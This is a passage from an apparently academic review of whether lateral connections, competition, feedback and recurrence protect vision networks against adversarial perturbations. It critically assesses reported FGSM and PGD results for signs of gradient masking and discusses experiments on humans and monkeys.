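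CNNEx applies these weights only once, to the response to the image, so it is feedforward in the same sense as Park and colleagues' model with separate excitation and inhibition.

When random black and white pixels replaced half of each handwritten digit image, the lateral weights raised accuracy from 46.94% to 63.30%, but they lowered accuracy on clean digits from 98.77% to 97.13%. On noisy CIFAR-10 images, the gains were only about one to two percentage points, and they disappeared when Hu and Mihalas also used two standard methods against overfitting.

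Hu and Mihalas describe noise as "a random, non-targeted adversarial attack", but tests with random noise measure a network's average performance, while adversarial attacks are designed to find its worst case. They leave adversarial images to future work, so their results support a modest claim about noise but don't show that the network is immune to attacks.

### Lateral kernels and a one-step attack

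Montobbio, Bonnasse-Gahot and colleagues (2019), in *KerCNNs*, did run an attack. Their lateral kernels need no training of their own, because the researchers calculate them from the similarity between the layer's feedforward filters. After a first feedforward response h(1), a layer repeats the update

h(t) = ½ (K ∗ h(t−1) + h(t−1))

where K is the lateral kernel. All the weights in K are positive, so units can only excite each other. The updates are also linear, which means that running more of them amounts to smoothing the layer's activity more widely. As in Tang and colleagues' attractor model, the image sets the starting state and does not enter again.

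The researchers trained two-layer networks on clean images and tested them on images damaged in one of three ways. They placed four soft patches over the image, cut it into strips and shifted the strips by a few pixels, or applied FGSM, an attack that changes the image by a single step along the gradient. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the base network and the best KerCNN. The limits on the FGSM changes are ten times smaller for CIFAR-10 than for the digits.

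| | Digits, base | Digits, KerCNN | CIFAR-10, base | CIFAR-10, KerCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.05 | 99.08 | 75.64 | 75.57 |
| Patches (standard deviation 15 pixels) | 25.73 | 52.47 | 22.89 | 23.57 |
| Strips shifted by up to 2 pixels | 61.14 | 85.45 | 27.70 | 43.33 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.1 or 0.01 | 74.54 | 86.89 | 21.80 | 35.55 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.2 or 0.02 | 13.82 | 44.37 | 5.32 | 18.66 |

The "best KerCNN" is a different network in almost every row. Each layer has its own number of updates, and the researchers picked the combination that did best on each kind and amount of damage. Someone using the network would have to choose these numbers without knowing what damage to expect. Montobbio and colleagues acknowledge this problem but add that networks with one or two updates per layer still beat the base network in practically all the tests.

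With that reservation, the results with patches and strips are good evidence that the kernels help with damage the network never saw in training. On digits, the best number of updates also grew with patch size, as we would expect if activity has to spread across a wider gap. On CIFAR-10, however, the kernels hardly helped with patches.

The FGSM results support a much weaker conclusion. They show that KerCNNs make fewer errors than the base network after one step in one direction, and a PGD attack with many steps might remove the whole advantage. The paper illustrates FGSM with perturbations computed against the base network and does not specify whether each KerCNN was tested on perturbations computed against itself. If not, the test was a transfer attack, which is weaker still. Even so, the best KerCNN correctly classified only 13.53% of CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation limit of 0.025,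 which is below the usual 8/255 (about 0.031).

Montobbio and colleagues also tested networks with learned lateral kernels, as in Spoerer and colleagues' BL network, keeping the total number of weights the same. In most tests on damaged images, these networks did no better than the base network. Spoerer and colleagues had trained their networks on images with debris, whereas Montobbio and colleagues used only clean images for training, so learned lateral connections seem to help mainly with the kind of damage they were trained on. The networks with learned lateral kernels beat the KerCNNs only under FGSM with a limit above 0.2, and only when the lateral connections were in the first layer.

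### Competition between similar features

Lateral connections can also make units compete. In the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), a layer tries to reconstruct its input from as few features as possible. It looks for the outputs C that minimize

½ ‖X − C ⊛ Φ‖² + λ ‖C‖₁

X is the input, Φ is the set of learned features, and C ⊛ Φ is the sum of the features weighted by the outputs, C. The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the outputs, so a larger λ leaves fewer units active, producing what researchers call a sparse code.

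The layer finds this code by running a differential equation, which Dibbo, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *LCANets++*, write in this form:

dM/dt = (1/γ) [D − M − C ∗ S + C]

D is the drive, which measures how well each feature matches the input. M is the internal state of each unit, S holds the similarity of every pair of features, and γ sets the update speed. For nonnegative M, the output C is M minus λ, or zero if M is below λ. The term C ∗ S makes active units inhibit those with similar features, and the final C cancels each unit's inhibition of itself. The drive acts at every step, so the input can keep correcting the layer.

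Take two features of length 1 with a similarity of 0.8, an image identical to feature A, and λ = 0.3. The drives are 1 for unit A and 0.8 for unit B. If the states start at these values, the outputs are 0.7 and 0.5. A time step of half of γ gives

M_A = 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 1 − 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.8

M_B = 0.8 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.52

A's output is now 0.5 and B's is 0.22. B has lost more than A because A was inhibiting it more strongly. With further steps, B's output falls to zero and A's returns to 0.7, so only the matching feature remains.

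### Why competition might blunt small perturbations

An ordinary unit responds equally to all images that match its feature equally well, whatever else they contain. These images form a flat surface in the space of possible images. Paiton and colleagues argued in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* (2020) that lateral inhibition curves this surface and makes the unit more selective. On their account, an attack must then change the image in a way that resembles a real feature, and imperceptible changes lose much of their effect. Also in 2020, Kim and colleagues proposed that sparse coding could help explain why biological vision resists adversarial perturbations.

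In the two-unit example, competition blocks small changes to the image but makes the outputs more sensitive to larger ones. Suppose an attacker adds a change of size b, at right angles to feature A and in the direction that makes the image more like feature B. Up to b = 0.1, B's state stays below the threshold and neither output changes, which is the blunting that the theory predicts. Above 0.1, B's output rises by 1.67 for each further unit of change, and A's falls by 1.33. Without competition, B's output would rise by only 0.6 per unit and A's would not change.

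B overtakes A at b = 1/3 with or without competition, because at that point the image matches both features equally well. Competition makes the layer's output clearer on both sides of this boundary without moving it. It also makes the outputs more sensitive when both units are active, and later layers could pass this sensitivity on. This two-unit example shows that a sparse code isn't necessarily robust, though it can't establish how a trained network behaves.

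### Sparse coding under a white-box attack

In *LCANets*, Teti and colleagues (2022) tested the theory by placing an LCA layer in front of a convolutional network, a design motivated by evidence that activity in V1 is sparse. They report that the networks recognized clean images and actions about as well as other networks and were more robust to corruptions and noise than any earlier ones.

They also ran what they describe as the first attacks designed with full knowledge of a sparse coding layer in a convolutional network. Contrary to the earlier hypotheses, such layers were "not very robust to white-box attacks". This result is reliable because a successful attack produces real errors.

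Teti and colleagues did find that adding an LCA layer made adversarially trained networks significantly more robust to corruptions and attacks. Competition may therefore add to the robustness gained from adversarial training, much as stability did when researchers combined a stabilized neural ODE with TRADES.

### Competition in two layers

Dibbo and colleagues, who include Teti, tried to solve the problem with more LCA layers. They worked with sound instead of images and trained small networks to distinguish the spoken words "yes", "no" and "stop". The plain network has two convolutional layers. LCANet puts one LCA layer in front of the convolutional layers, and LCANet++ replaces both of them with LCA layers. The attacks changed a set of features that summarize the sound's frequencies, rather than the recording itself. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each L-infinity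 limit:

| | 0 | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, FGSM | 86.6 | 43.9 | 19.6 | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| LCANet, FGSM | 93.9 | 26.1 | 12.3 | 9.2 | 6.2 |
| LCANet++, FGSM | 95.0 | 67.9 | 41.8 | 41.7 | 41.4 |
| Plain network, PGD | 86.6 | 38.2 | 14.7 | 7.3 | 2.5 |
| LCANet, PGD | 93.9 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LCANet++, PGD | 95.0 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |

The network with one LCA layer did far worse under PGD than the plain network, which agrees with the 2022 result. The network with two LCA layers seems much more robust, and Dibbo and colleagues present it that way, but its scores show two of the warning signs of gradient masking.

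PGD did less damage than FGSM at every limit from 0.016 upwards. At 0.016, LCANet++ kept 58.5% accuracy under PGD and 41.8% under FGSM, so its worst-case accuracy at that limit is at most 41.8%.

Accuracy also barely fell as the perturbation limit grew. It dropped from 58.8% to 56.7% under PGD as the limit tripled, and was almost constant under FGSM from 0.016 to 0.03. A larger limit allows every perturbation that a smaller one does and many more. A network's true accuracy could be flat over some range, but these small changes, together with PGD's failure to match FGSM, suggest that the attack got stuck.

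The paper does not state the number or size of PGD's steps, whether the attack restarted from several points, or how it computed gradients through the LCA layers. Units below the threshold pass no gradient back, and Dibbo and colleagues chose a high λ of 1.00 to make the code sparser. Two such layers in a row may therefore leave the attack little gradient to follow. That would explain the scores, but nobody has confirmed it for this network.

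A black-box attack could have checked for gradient masking, but the one in the paper was too weak. The attacker trained a substitute network on the target's answers and transferred perturbations from it to the target. At a limit of 0.05, this lowered the plain network's accuracy only from 86.6% to 86.0%, while random noise of the same size lowered it to 85.6%. Because the attack barely affected the undefended network, it can't show whether a defended one is robust.

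The evidence about noise is also weaker than it looks. LCANet++ was more accurate than the plain network at every level of random noise in the sound features, but it was already more than eight points more accurate without noise. At the strongest noise level, its accuracy had fallen by 5.0 points, while the plain network's had fallen by 1.0. With background noise in the recordings, LCANet++ lost somewhat less accuracy than the plain network. Adding LCA layers to a larger network, ResNet18, made almost no difference.

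### Competition with random winners

Units can also compete in small groups, with only one unit in each group staying active. Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, choose the winner at random, with better odds for units that respond more strongly. The competition happens once, within a single forward pass. On handwritten digits, their best network kept 93.5% accuracy under PGD attack, compared with 92.5% for an adversarially trained network with ten times as many parameters.

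One of the networks correctly classified 96.13% of clean digits and 97.0% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Worst-case accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy on the same images, so perhaps the attack covered only some of the images, or a different random draw of winners corrected some errors by chance. A convincing attack would also have to average over many such draws.

A follow-up paper, *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness*, combines these units with adversarial training on PGD perturbations. To show that the competition contributes to the resulting robustness, we would need to compare this network with one that has ordinary units and the same adversarial training.

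### Gap junctions in a model retina

Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, moved the lateral connections into the eye. Gap junctions are channels through which current flows directly between neighbouring cells. In the model, each pixel drives one light-sensitive cell, whose voltage V changes according to

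c · dV/dt = −g_L (V − E_L) + Σ g (V_neighbour − V) + I

I is the current produced by the pixel, c is the cell's capacitance, and the term with g_L pulls the voltage back to its resting value E_L. The sum pulls each cell's voltage toward its neighbours' voltages, with a strength set by g, so the filter smooths the image. After 300 ms of simulated time, the peak voltage of each cell becomes the input to an ordinary convolutional network.

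The researchers tested three such networks on gray CIFAR-10 images, with FGSM at a limit of 0.015 and 30 steps of PGD at a limit of 0.03:

| | FGSM | PGD | FGSM, trained with noise | PGD, trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 with filter | 56.94 | 47.52 | 75.71 | 83.09 |
| VGG19 with filter | 70.89 | 68.41 | 69.92 | 69.13 |
| Inception V3 with filter | 56.04 | 43.61 | 79.44 | 84.98 |

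Other ways of cleaning up the image, such as JPEG compression, left only about 20% accuracy under FGSM and 10% under PGD. But after training with noise, two of the networks were more accurate under 30 steps of PGD than under a single step half as large, which is another warning sign.

In this case, Yue and colleagues found the cause themselves. They had computed the perturbations without the filter's gradient and filtered the images afterwards. When they rewrote the filter as a recurrent network of 600 steps and passed the gradient through every step, both attacks succeeded. They conclude that gap junctions probably mask the true gradient.

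Smoothing can defeat an attacker who ignores it. If an attack changes three adjacent pixels by +ε, −ε and +ε, their average changes by only ε/3. An attacker who accounts for the smoothing changes all three by +ε, and the average changes by the full ε. The filter removes the fine patterns that unprotected networks are sensitive to but lets coarser ones through.

Yue and colleagues argue that their result is biologically relevant because the cortex sends no feedback to the retina. That seems irrelevant, since the attacker calculates the gradient on a copy of the system and no signal has to travel from the cortex to the eye. The attacker would need a good model of the retina, but that is a practical obstacle rather than a kind of robustness.

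### A lateral rule from the Game of Life

Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, add a fixed rule to each layer that they call lateral inhibition. It comes from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. In their convolutional network, a unit's output is

(1 − z) · B(m) + z · S(m)

Here z is the unit's own activity, scaled between 0 and 1, and m is the average of the eight surrounding values in the layer's input. B is largest when m is about 5/8, and S when m is about 3/8. The rule uses the layer's input rather than its earlier output, so this network is feedforward too.

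For the convolutional network, the Game of Life rule raised average accuracy under pixel noise from 76.4% to 91.7%. Mixing a blurred copy of the layer's input into its output gave 87.2 to 90.9%, depending on the strength of the blur. Most of the gain therefore came from local averaging.

Cohen and Gilmore also pasted a bright square into images of digits. A square of 10 by 10 pixels changed 17.0% of correct answers with the rule and 21.3% without it, and squares of up to 6 by 6 pixels changed fewer than 7% in both cases. The square resembled an adversarial patch, but it was plain and randomly placed, whereas an attacker would optimize the patch's pixels and perhaps its position. The test therefore measures the effect of occlusion and distraction, and its result can't be compared with accuracy under attack.

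Anyone who attacks this network will have to be careful with its gradient, because the first layer rescales each image by the image's own contrast and the standard backward pass treats that rescaling as fixed. For changes in contrast, the error in the gradient was several times the true value.

The rescaling also creates a weakness that random noise on ordinary digits doesn't reveal. Cohen and Gilmore reduced the contrast of test digits to 10⁻⁵ of the original, so that each image looked plain gray. The network still classified 80% of them correctly, but it assigned every blank image to the same class with full confidence. On a blank image, a change roughly 3,000 times smaller than the usual 8/255 limit can therefore determine the network's answer.

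## Feedback and iterative refinement under attack

Feedback allows a network to compare activity in its lower layers with its current interpretation of the image. Predictive coding works this way, with a higher layer predicting the activity of a lower one, as in the model that reproduced Issa and colleagues' recordings.

As with the filling in of hidden parts, such feedback could strengthen an error if an attack has already changed the first guess.

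### Adding predictions to a trained network

In *Predify*, Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021) added predictive coding to VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, two feedforward networks pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. They divided VGG16 into five stages and EfficientNetB0 into eight, and gave each stage feedback weights to reconstruct the activity of the stage below. They trained these weights on clean photographs without labels and left the feedforward weights unchanged.

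An ordinary forward pass sets the starting activity. At every later time step, stage n updates its activity e:

eₙ(t+1) = β W_f eₙ₋₁(t+1) + λ dₙ(t) + (1 − β − λ) eₙ(t) − α ∇εₙ₋₁(t)

The four terms do different jobs:

- The feedforward term, β W_f eₙ₋₁(t+1), brings in the activity of the stage below. For the lowest stage this is the image itself, which never changes.
- The feedback term, λ dₙ(t), pulls the stage toward the reconstruction dₙ that the stage above makes of it.
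- The memory term, (1 − β − λ) eₙ(t), keeps part of the stage's previous activity.
- The error term, α ∇εₙ₋₁(t), uses the mean squared difference ε between the activity of the stage below and this stage's reconstruction of it. Subtracting the gradient changes the stage so that its reconstruction improves.

In the main experiments β was 0.8, λ was 0.1 and α was 0.01, which gives feedback little weight. Suppose a unit starts at 1, with a feedforward input of 1 and a prediction from above of 0.6. Ignoring the error term, the first update gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.96, and further updates settle at about 0.956, only a ninth of the way to the prediction. Small corrections can add up over several stages, but the feedforward input has the largest weight, and an attacker can control it through the image.

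### Small gains over time

At time step 0 each network is identical to its feedforward original, so any later change must come from the added dynamics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for photographs with Gaussian noise:

| Noise (standard deviation) | VGG16, step 0 | VGG16, step 15 | EfficientNetB0, step 0 | EfficientNetB0, step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.63 | 71.47 | 77.29 | 75.35 |
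| 0.50 | 35.61 | 38.59 | 57.66 | 56.24 |
| 0.75 | 16.69 | 18.46 | 37.11 | 41.05 |
| 1.00 | 5.59 | 7.05 | 17.03 | 23.59 |

VGG16's accuracy rose by up to three percentage points. EfficientNetB0 gained more under strong noise but lost accuracy on clean and moderately noisy photographs. Choksi and colleagues also found that the activity for a noisy photograph moved closer to the activity for its clean version at every stage, although the feedback weights had never been trained on noisy images.

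On 19 kinds of corruption from ImageNet-C, the original settings reduced errors for four kinds of added noise but did not reduce the average error. The average improved after the researchers tuned the coefficients on photographs with Gaussian noise, which is also one of the 19 corruptions. When they added the same dynamics to ResNets, they could make the networks more robust to each kind of noise separately but had trouble finding one setting that worked for every kind. Some of the benefit therefore depends on knowing what damage to expect, as it did with the KerCNNs.

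For the attacks, the researchers chose 1,000 photographs that the network classified correctly at every time step. The attacks were targeted, so each had to produce one particular wrong label. Two of them, the basic iterative method and PGD from random starting points, followed the gradient over many steps. A third, HopSkipJump, uses only the network's decisions, and the researchers ran it on 100 photographs with EfficientNetB0.

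On average, every attack succeeded less often at later time steps, though the trend reversed at some perturbation sizes. The improvement was small, since an attacker needed only a slightly larger perturbation to fool the network. Choksi and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are still far behind the best defenses.

Even this small gain may be overstated. A targeted attack counts as a failure if the network gives a wrong label other than the target, so a lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers. Gradients also have to pass through more computation at later steps, which can weaken an attack without making the network more robust. HopSkipJump avoids the second problem, but 100 photographs is a small sample for measuring a small effect.

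Still, the comparison is unusually well controlled. The same feedforward weights produced the answers at steps 0 and 15, so training cannot explain the difference between them. If the gain persists under stronger, untargeted attacks, the feedback dynamics are responsible for it.

An earlier predictive coding network, by Wen and colleagues, shows why this kind of baseline matters. Its accuracy seemed to rise from about 60% to more than 70% as it ran for more steps. Choksi and colleagues examined the code and found that the figures came from seven separate networks, each trained to answer at a different step. Better learning rates alone raised the feedforward baseline to 70%, and an extra normalization raised it to 72%, level with the recurrent network. The apparent benefit of recurrence in Wen's network came from a poorly trained baseline.

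### Feedback that generates features

Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, make a stronger claim for a network they call CNN-F. (They are not the group that tested the stabilized neural ODE.) After a first forward pass, a feedback pathway generates the features that would fit the network's current guess. The features h then move part of the way toward the generated features g, and the network classifies them again:

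h(t+1) = h(t) + η (g(t+1) − h(t))

The aim is for the label, features and hidden variables to agree. Huang and colleagues argue that reaching this agreement restores a perturbed image to something like its clean version.

Feedback in CNN-F also determines which inputs a unit passes on. If the feedback to a unit is positive or zero, the unit sets negative inputs to zero, as usual. If the feedback is negative, the unit reverses the sign of its input before applying the same rule, so an input of −0.4 becomes 0.4 instead of 0. A slight change in feedback can therefore make the output jump, and an attacker has to approximate the gradient at the jump.

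Without adversarial training, a small CNN-F was more robust than the matching feedforward network to FGSM and to 40 steps of PGD on Fashion-MNIST. The researchers attacked CNN-F using either the gradient of the output after the first forward pass or the gradient of the final output (the "end-to-end" attack). The end-to-end attack was weaker, although it should have been stronger because it targets the network's final answer. The researchers attribute this to the approximated gradient and the depth of the unrolled network.

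The CNN-F paper rightly reported the results of the stronger of the two attacks. But an attack on the first pass ignores the feedback, so it affects the final answer only as a transfer attack would. Neither attack combined full knowledge of the network with a reliable gradient, so the advantage CNN-F showed without adversarial training could be partly or wholly due to gradient masking.

The researchers also combined CNN-F with adversarial training. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. CNN-F ran for two iterations, and its prediction came from either its last output or the average of all its outputs. The feedforward network has only one pass, so both versions of an attack are the same for it.

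| | Feedforward | CNN-F, last output | CNN-F, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.09 | 78.68 | 80.27 |
| PGD on the first pass | 42.31 | 48.90 | 48.72 |
| PGD end to end | 42.31 | 49.35 | 55.02 |
| SPSA on the first pass | 66.61 | 68.75 | 71.56 |
| SPSA end to end | 66.61 | 51.46 | 58.83 |
| Transfer from the feedforward network | – | 66.19 | 67.09 |

Under the most damaging attack, CNN-F beat the feedforward network by more than six points. It led under every setting the researchers tried, though by as little as 2.3 points. On Fashion-MNIST, its lead was between one and three points.

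The results for SPSA, the gradient-free attack, cast doubt on these figures. SPSA left the feedforward network with 24 points more accuracy than PGD did, but it left the final output of CNN-F with only two to four points more. If the larger gap is typical, PGD with a correct end-to-end gradient should have pushed CNN-F well below 49%. The comparison doesn't prove that it would have, but it suggests that the end-to-end PGD attack used poor gradients.

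The gain may also come from training. CNN-F learned from clean and adversarial images together, with an extra loss that pulled the features generated from an adversarial image toward those of the clean one. Feedforward networks are not normally trained this way. The results for adversarially trained networks also don't include CNN-F's accuracy after its first pass. If that accuracy was already close to 49%, the feedback contributed little at test time, and the benefit came from training with it.

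### Repeated reconstruction in a transformer

Networks can also refine an estimate within a single layer. Shi, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Attention Emerges from Recurrent Sparse Reconstruction*, replaced the attention layers of vision transformers with layers that compute a sparse code, much as the locally competitive algorithm does. Each layer updates its code three times. The researchers show that ordinary attention resembles a single update without the penalty that makes the code sparse.

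Under a PGD attack on ImageNet, the best version of this layer raised the accuracy of two transformers, DeiT from 11.9% to 13.7% and RVT from 11.1% to 11.7%. In GFNet, a network that mixes information across the image without attention, accuracy rose from 7.6% to 16.2%. One of the three versions made both DeiT and RVT less robust.

These figures are weak evidence about the effect of recurrence. Shi and colleagues changed how DeiT cuts up images and computes attention before they added their layer, and those changes raised its accuracy from 6.2% to 11.9%. That increase is about three times the gain from the layer itself. In GFNet, the layer added recurrence along with a form of attention and almost 50% more computation. The researchers varied the number of updates only on ImageNet-C, where three to five worked better than one or seven. A similar comparison under attack would have been more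 informative.

### A network with the wiring of a fly

The networks so far borrowed a principle from the brain. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tests FlyNet, a network whose connections come from an actual brain. It has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, taken from a connectome (a map of every synapse) of the fruit fly's visual system. Training could change only 734 parameters, such as the speed of each type of neuron. FlyNet learned to estimate optical flow, the movement of each part of the image from one moment to the next.

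The task in this study was to detect collisions, not to recognize objects. A simulated sphere or cube approached the observer, and a decoder predicted from the network's activity whether the object would hit or miss. The attacker could change only the object's texture, so the perturbation grew on the retina as the object came closer.

The researchers measured robustness by averaging accuracy over a range of perturbation sizes x:

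R = 1/(x_max − x_min) · ∫ Acc(x) dx

R is 1 if every answer stays correct at every perturbation size, and 0.5 if accuracy falls linearly from 100% to zero over the range of sizes. The value depends on the chosen range, so it can't be compared with robust accuracy at a fixed limit such as 8/255. The perturbations were also larger than those in most image experiments. The smallest ones that reliably fooled FlyNet under the Carlini-Wagner attack had an average L2 size of about 16. If spread evenly over a 128 by 128 pixel texture, a perturbation of that size changes each pixel by an eighth of the range from black to white.

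The table compares FlyNet with two recurrent networks of the same type, CTRNN and sCTRNN, which lack the fly's detailed wiring. CTRNN has about five times as many connections as FlyNet, and sCTRNN has the same number. The last two rows show feedforward convolutional networks that take two or ten video frames at once as input.

| | Random noise on texture | PGD, L2 | PGD, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
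| FlyNet | 0.989 | 0.379 | 0.569 |
| CTRNN | 0.991 | 0.537 | 0.658 |
| sCTRNN | 0.985 | 0.616 | 0.675 |
| Feedforward, 2 frames | 0.931 | 0.385 | 0.592 |
| Feedforward, 10 frames | 0.993 | 0.448 | 0.605 |

FlyNet coped well with random noise, flicker, fog and camera shake, with an R of at least 0.87 for each. Optimized textures fooled it about as easily as the two-frame feedforward network. The fly's wiring also gave no protection, since the two networks without it did better under every attack. FlyNet's advantage was that it needed only 0.186 billion operations to process a test video, roughly a quarter of what CTRNN needed.

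Recurrence isn't necessary for resistance to common corruptions either. Slow-responding neurons average out disturbances that change from frame to frame, and a feedforward network can get a similar benefit from more input frames. When given ten frames instead of two, one such network became more robust to all the common corruptions.

### What the textures exploit

The adversarial textures looked unlike anything in FlyNet's training, but this doesn't explain why they fooled it. Garcia-Duran and colleagues started from a texture that made the network miss a collision and searched for the nearest one that restored the correct answer. The new texture was just as far from the training textures, yet the decoder could again read the object's position and speed from the network.

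The textures instead disturb a simple calculation that flies use to detect motion. It compares two neighbouring points, an inner one and an outer one, after a short delay τ:

g = average of [C_in(t−τ) · C_out(t) − C_out(t−τ) · C_in(t)]

C is the brightness at each point relative to the average. Suppose a bright edge of an approaching object reaches the inner point first and the outer point one delay later, raising C by 1 at each. The first product is 1 and the second is 0, so g is positive, which signals expansion. If the object's contrast flips between the two arrivals, C at the outer point is −1, g becomes −1, and the object seems to shrink.

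Flies and people both see motion reverse when contrast flips in this way, an illusion called reverse-phi. FlyNet made the same error, and the adversarial textures shifted its motion-sensitive neurons in the same direction as the illusion did. The researchers then optimized textures only to lower g, without using the network, and the decoder's estimated probability of a collision fell to about 0.3. When they raised g instead, the probability stayed above 0.8.

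An attacker can fool FlyNet, a recurrent network, knowing only how flies detect motion. The weakness comes from a calculation that is useful for ordinary scenes, and the network's recurrence does not correct it.

### More iterations in RAFT

FlyNet updates its activity once per video frame, so it has no extra steps in which to reconsider an image. The same study includes a network that does. RAFT, a much larger network for optical flow, makes an estimate of the motion between two frames and then refines it by applying the same layers again. Garcia-Duran and colleagues ran it for 1, 6 and 12 iterations. They also trained a version, hexRAFT, on images as coarse as those that FlyNet receives. The table gives R under PGD:

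| Iterations | RAFT, L2 | RAFT, L-infinity | hexRAFT, L2 | hexRAFT, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.674 | 0.531 | 0.631 |
| 6 | 0.657 | 0.703 | 0.516 | 0.651 |
| 12 | 0.766 | 0.793 | 0.524 | 0.632 |

RAFT became clearly more robust between 6 and 12 iterations. The Carlini-Wagner attack also became less successful with each increase in iterations, and at 12 it never met the researchers' criterion for success, which was fooling the network on 80% of the frames. They call recurrent refinement a candidate for making networks robust to white-box attacks. In hexRAFT, however, more iterations made no consistent difference. HexRAFT used coarser images than RAFT and was trained differently, so we can't tell which of the two changes removed the effect.

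The black-box results suggest another explanation. More iterations did not protect RAFT against a gradient-free attack or against textures optimized for other networks. Under L-infinity transfer attacks, R was 0.744 with 6 iterations and 0.741 with 12. With 12 iterations, the transferred textures did more damage than PGD textures made for RAFT itself, which left R at 0.793. With 6 iterations, PGD was the stronger attack, as is normal.

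A transfer attack that beats a white-box attack is a warning sign of gradient masking. PGD had 100 steps and two random starts at every depth, which may not have been enough to find the worst textures through 12 iterations. At least part of RAFT's improvement therefore seems to come from the weakness of the attack. A longer attack from more starting points, or one that also used gradients from earlier iterations, could show how much of the improvement remains.

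The study's design adds to the uncertainty. The researchers trained a separate decoder for each number of iterations, so the decoders may account for some of the differences, and they tested only one trained copy of each network. The attacks also used only objects on a collision course, so a decoder biased toward answering "hit" would have looked more robust regardless of the network that fed it.

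## Adversarial perturbations shown to humans and aimed at monkey neurons

Tests of recurrent networks have not shown convincingly that recurrence protects against adversarial attacks, so much of the argument that it does depends on primates, which have recurrence and seem hard to fool. Experiments on people and monkeys have cast doubt on whether primates resist adversarial perturbations, and they provide much less evidence about whether recurrence helps primates resist.

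### Attacking a brain through a model

A white-box attack requires a gradient, and nobody can compute the gradient of a brain. Researchers instead use a transfer attack, in which they compute the perturbation on a network that substitutes for the brain.

Let r(x) be a neuron's response to image x, and let δ* be the perturbation that changes the model's response the most. Then

|r(x + δ*) − r(x)| ≤ maximum, over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of |r(x + δ) − r(x)|

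The sensitivity measured in the experiment is only a lower bound on the neuron's true sensitivity. Experiments on people's choices likewise give only a lower bound on how vulnerable people are. If a perturbation doesn't fool them, they may still be vulnerable to one the researchers didn't try.

For very small perturbations, we can treat the response as linear. Under an L2 limit, a perturbation that follows a model's gradient has an effect equal to the maximum possible effect multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the model's gradient and the brain's. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the cosine between a random direction and the brain's gradient is typically about 1/√150,528, or 1/388. If a model's gradient had a cosine of 0.1 with the brain's, its perturbation would have about 39 times the effect of random noise, but only 10% of the maximum. People's indifference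 to noise is therefore very weak evidence that they would resist a well-aimed attack.

### Brief exposures followed by masks

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried to make perturbations that would transfer from networks to people as easily as possible. They computed each perturbation against ten feedforward networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They preceded each network with a layer that blurs the image away from the centre of gaze, as the eye does. They let pixel values change by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255, four times the common limit of 8 and enough for people to notice.

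Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 ms (71 ms in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast noise patterns lasting 20 ms each. They chose between two categories: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The perturbation pushed the image toward the wrong category. For the control images, the researchers flipped the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its size and texture but removes nearly all of its effect on networks.

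People made more errors with the real perturbation than with the flipped one. In a later paper by an overlapping team, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). Only 22 of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs did worse with the real perturbation. Networks did far worse than people, with the perturbations succeeding 57 to 89% of the time against two networks that were not used to compute them.

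In another condition, neither of the available answers was correct. People might see an airplane perturbed toward "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. For all three pairs of categories, they chose the perturbation's target more often than chance. A perturbation that only degraded the image would not produce this bias.

### Does more time correct the error?

Showing a mask after a brief image is supposed to cut recurrent processing short. Elsayed and colleagues report that their images fooled people under these conditions, but generally not people who could look without a time limit. They take this as a sign that lateral and feedback connections matter for human robustness, and they offer two explanations. Recurrence might correct an error in the first wave of activity, or people with unlimited time might be just as vulnerable to other perturbations that feedforward networks are poorly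 suited to finding.

The evidence about unlimited viewing was informal. The researchers relied mostly on their own judgment of the images and invited readers to check the examples. They also surveyed 13 participants by email after the experiment about one picture of a spider that people often took for a snake.

A constant effect can also seem to disappear when a task becomes easy. Suppose that the evidence for the correct category varies from trial to trial along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that people err whenever it falls below zero. Let the perturbation always lower the evidence by 0.25. (These numbers are invented.)

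| | Average evidence | Errors without perturbation | Errors with perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief exposure | 0.8 | 21.2% | 29.1% |
| Long exposure | 2.5 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The perturbation adds eight points of error at the brief exposure and less than one at the long exposure, although nothing has corrected it.

A convincing comparison would show the same images to the same people with and without a time limit, and include flipped perturbations in both conditions. It would need a measure that avoids ceiling effects, such as which of two wrong categories people choose. If recurrence corrects the error, the bias toward the adversarial category should shrink with time. The mask would also have to vary separately from the exposure, because a longer exposure gives the eyes more information and more time to move, and gives recurrence more time to act.

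In the original experiment, when neither answer was correct, the perturbation significantly biased people's quick responses but not their slow ones. We would expect this if later processing removed the bias. But people may also have responded slowly when they were unsure of everything, and the researchers interpret the difference in terms of confidence.

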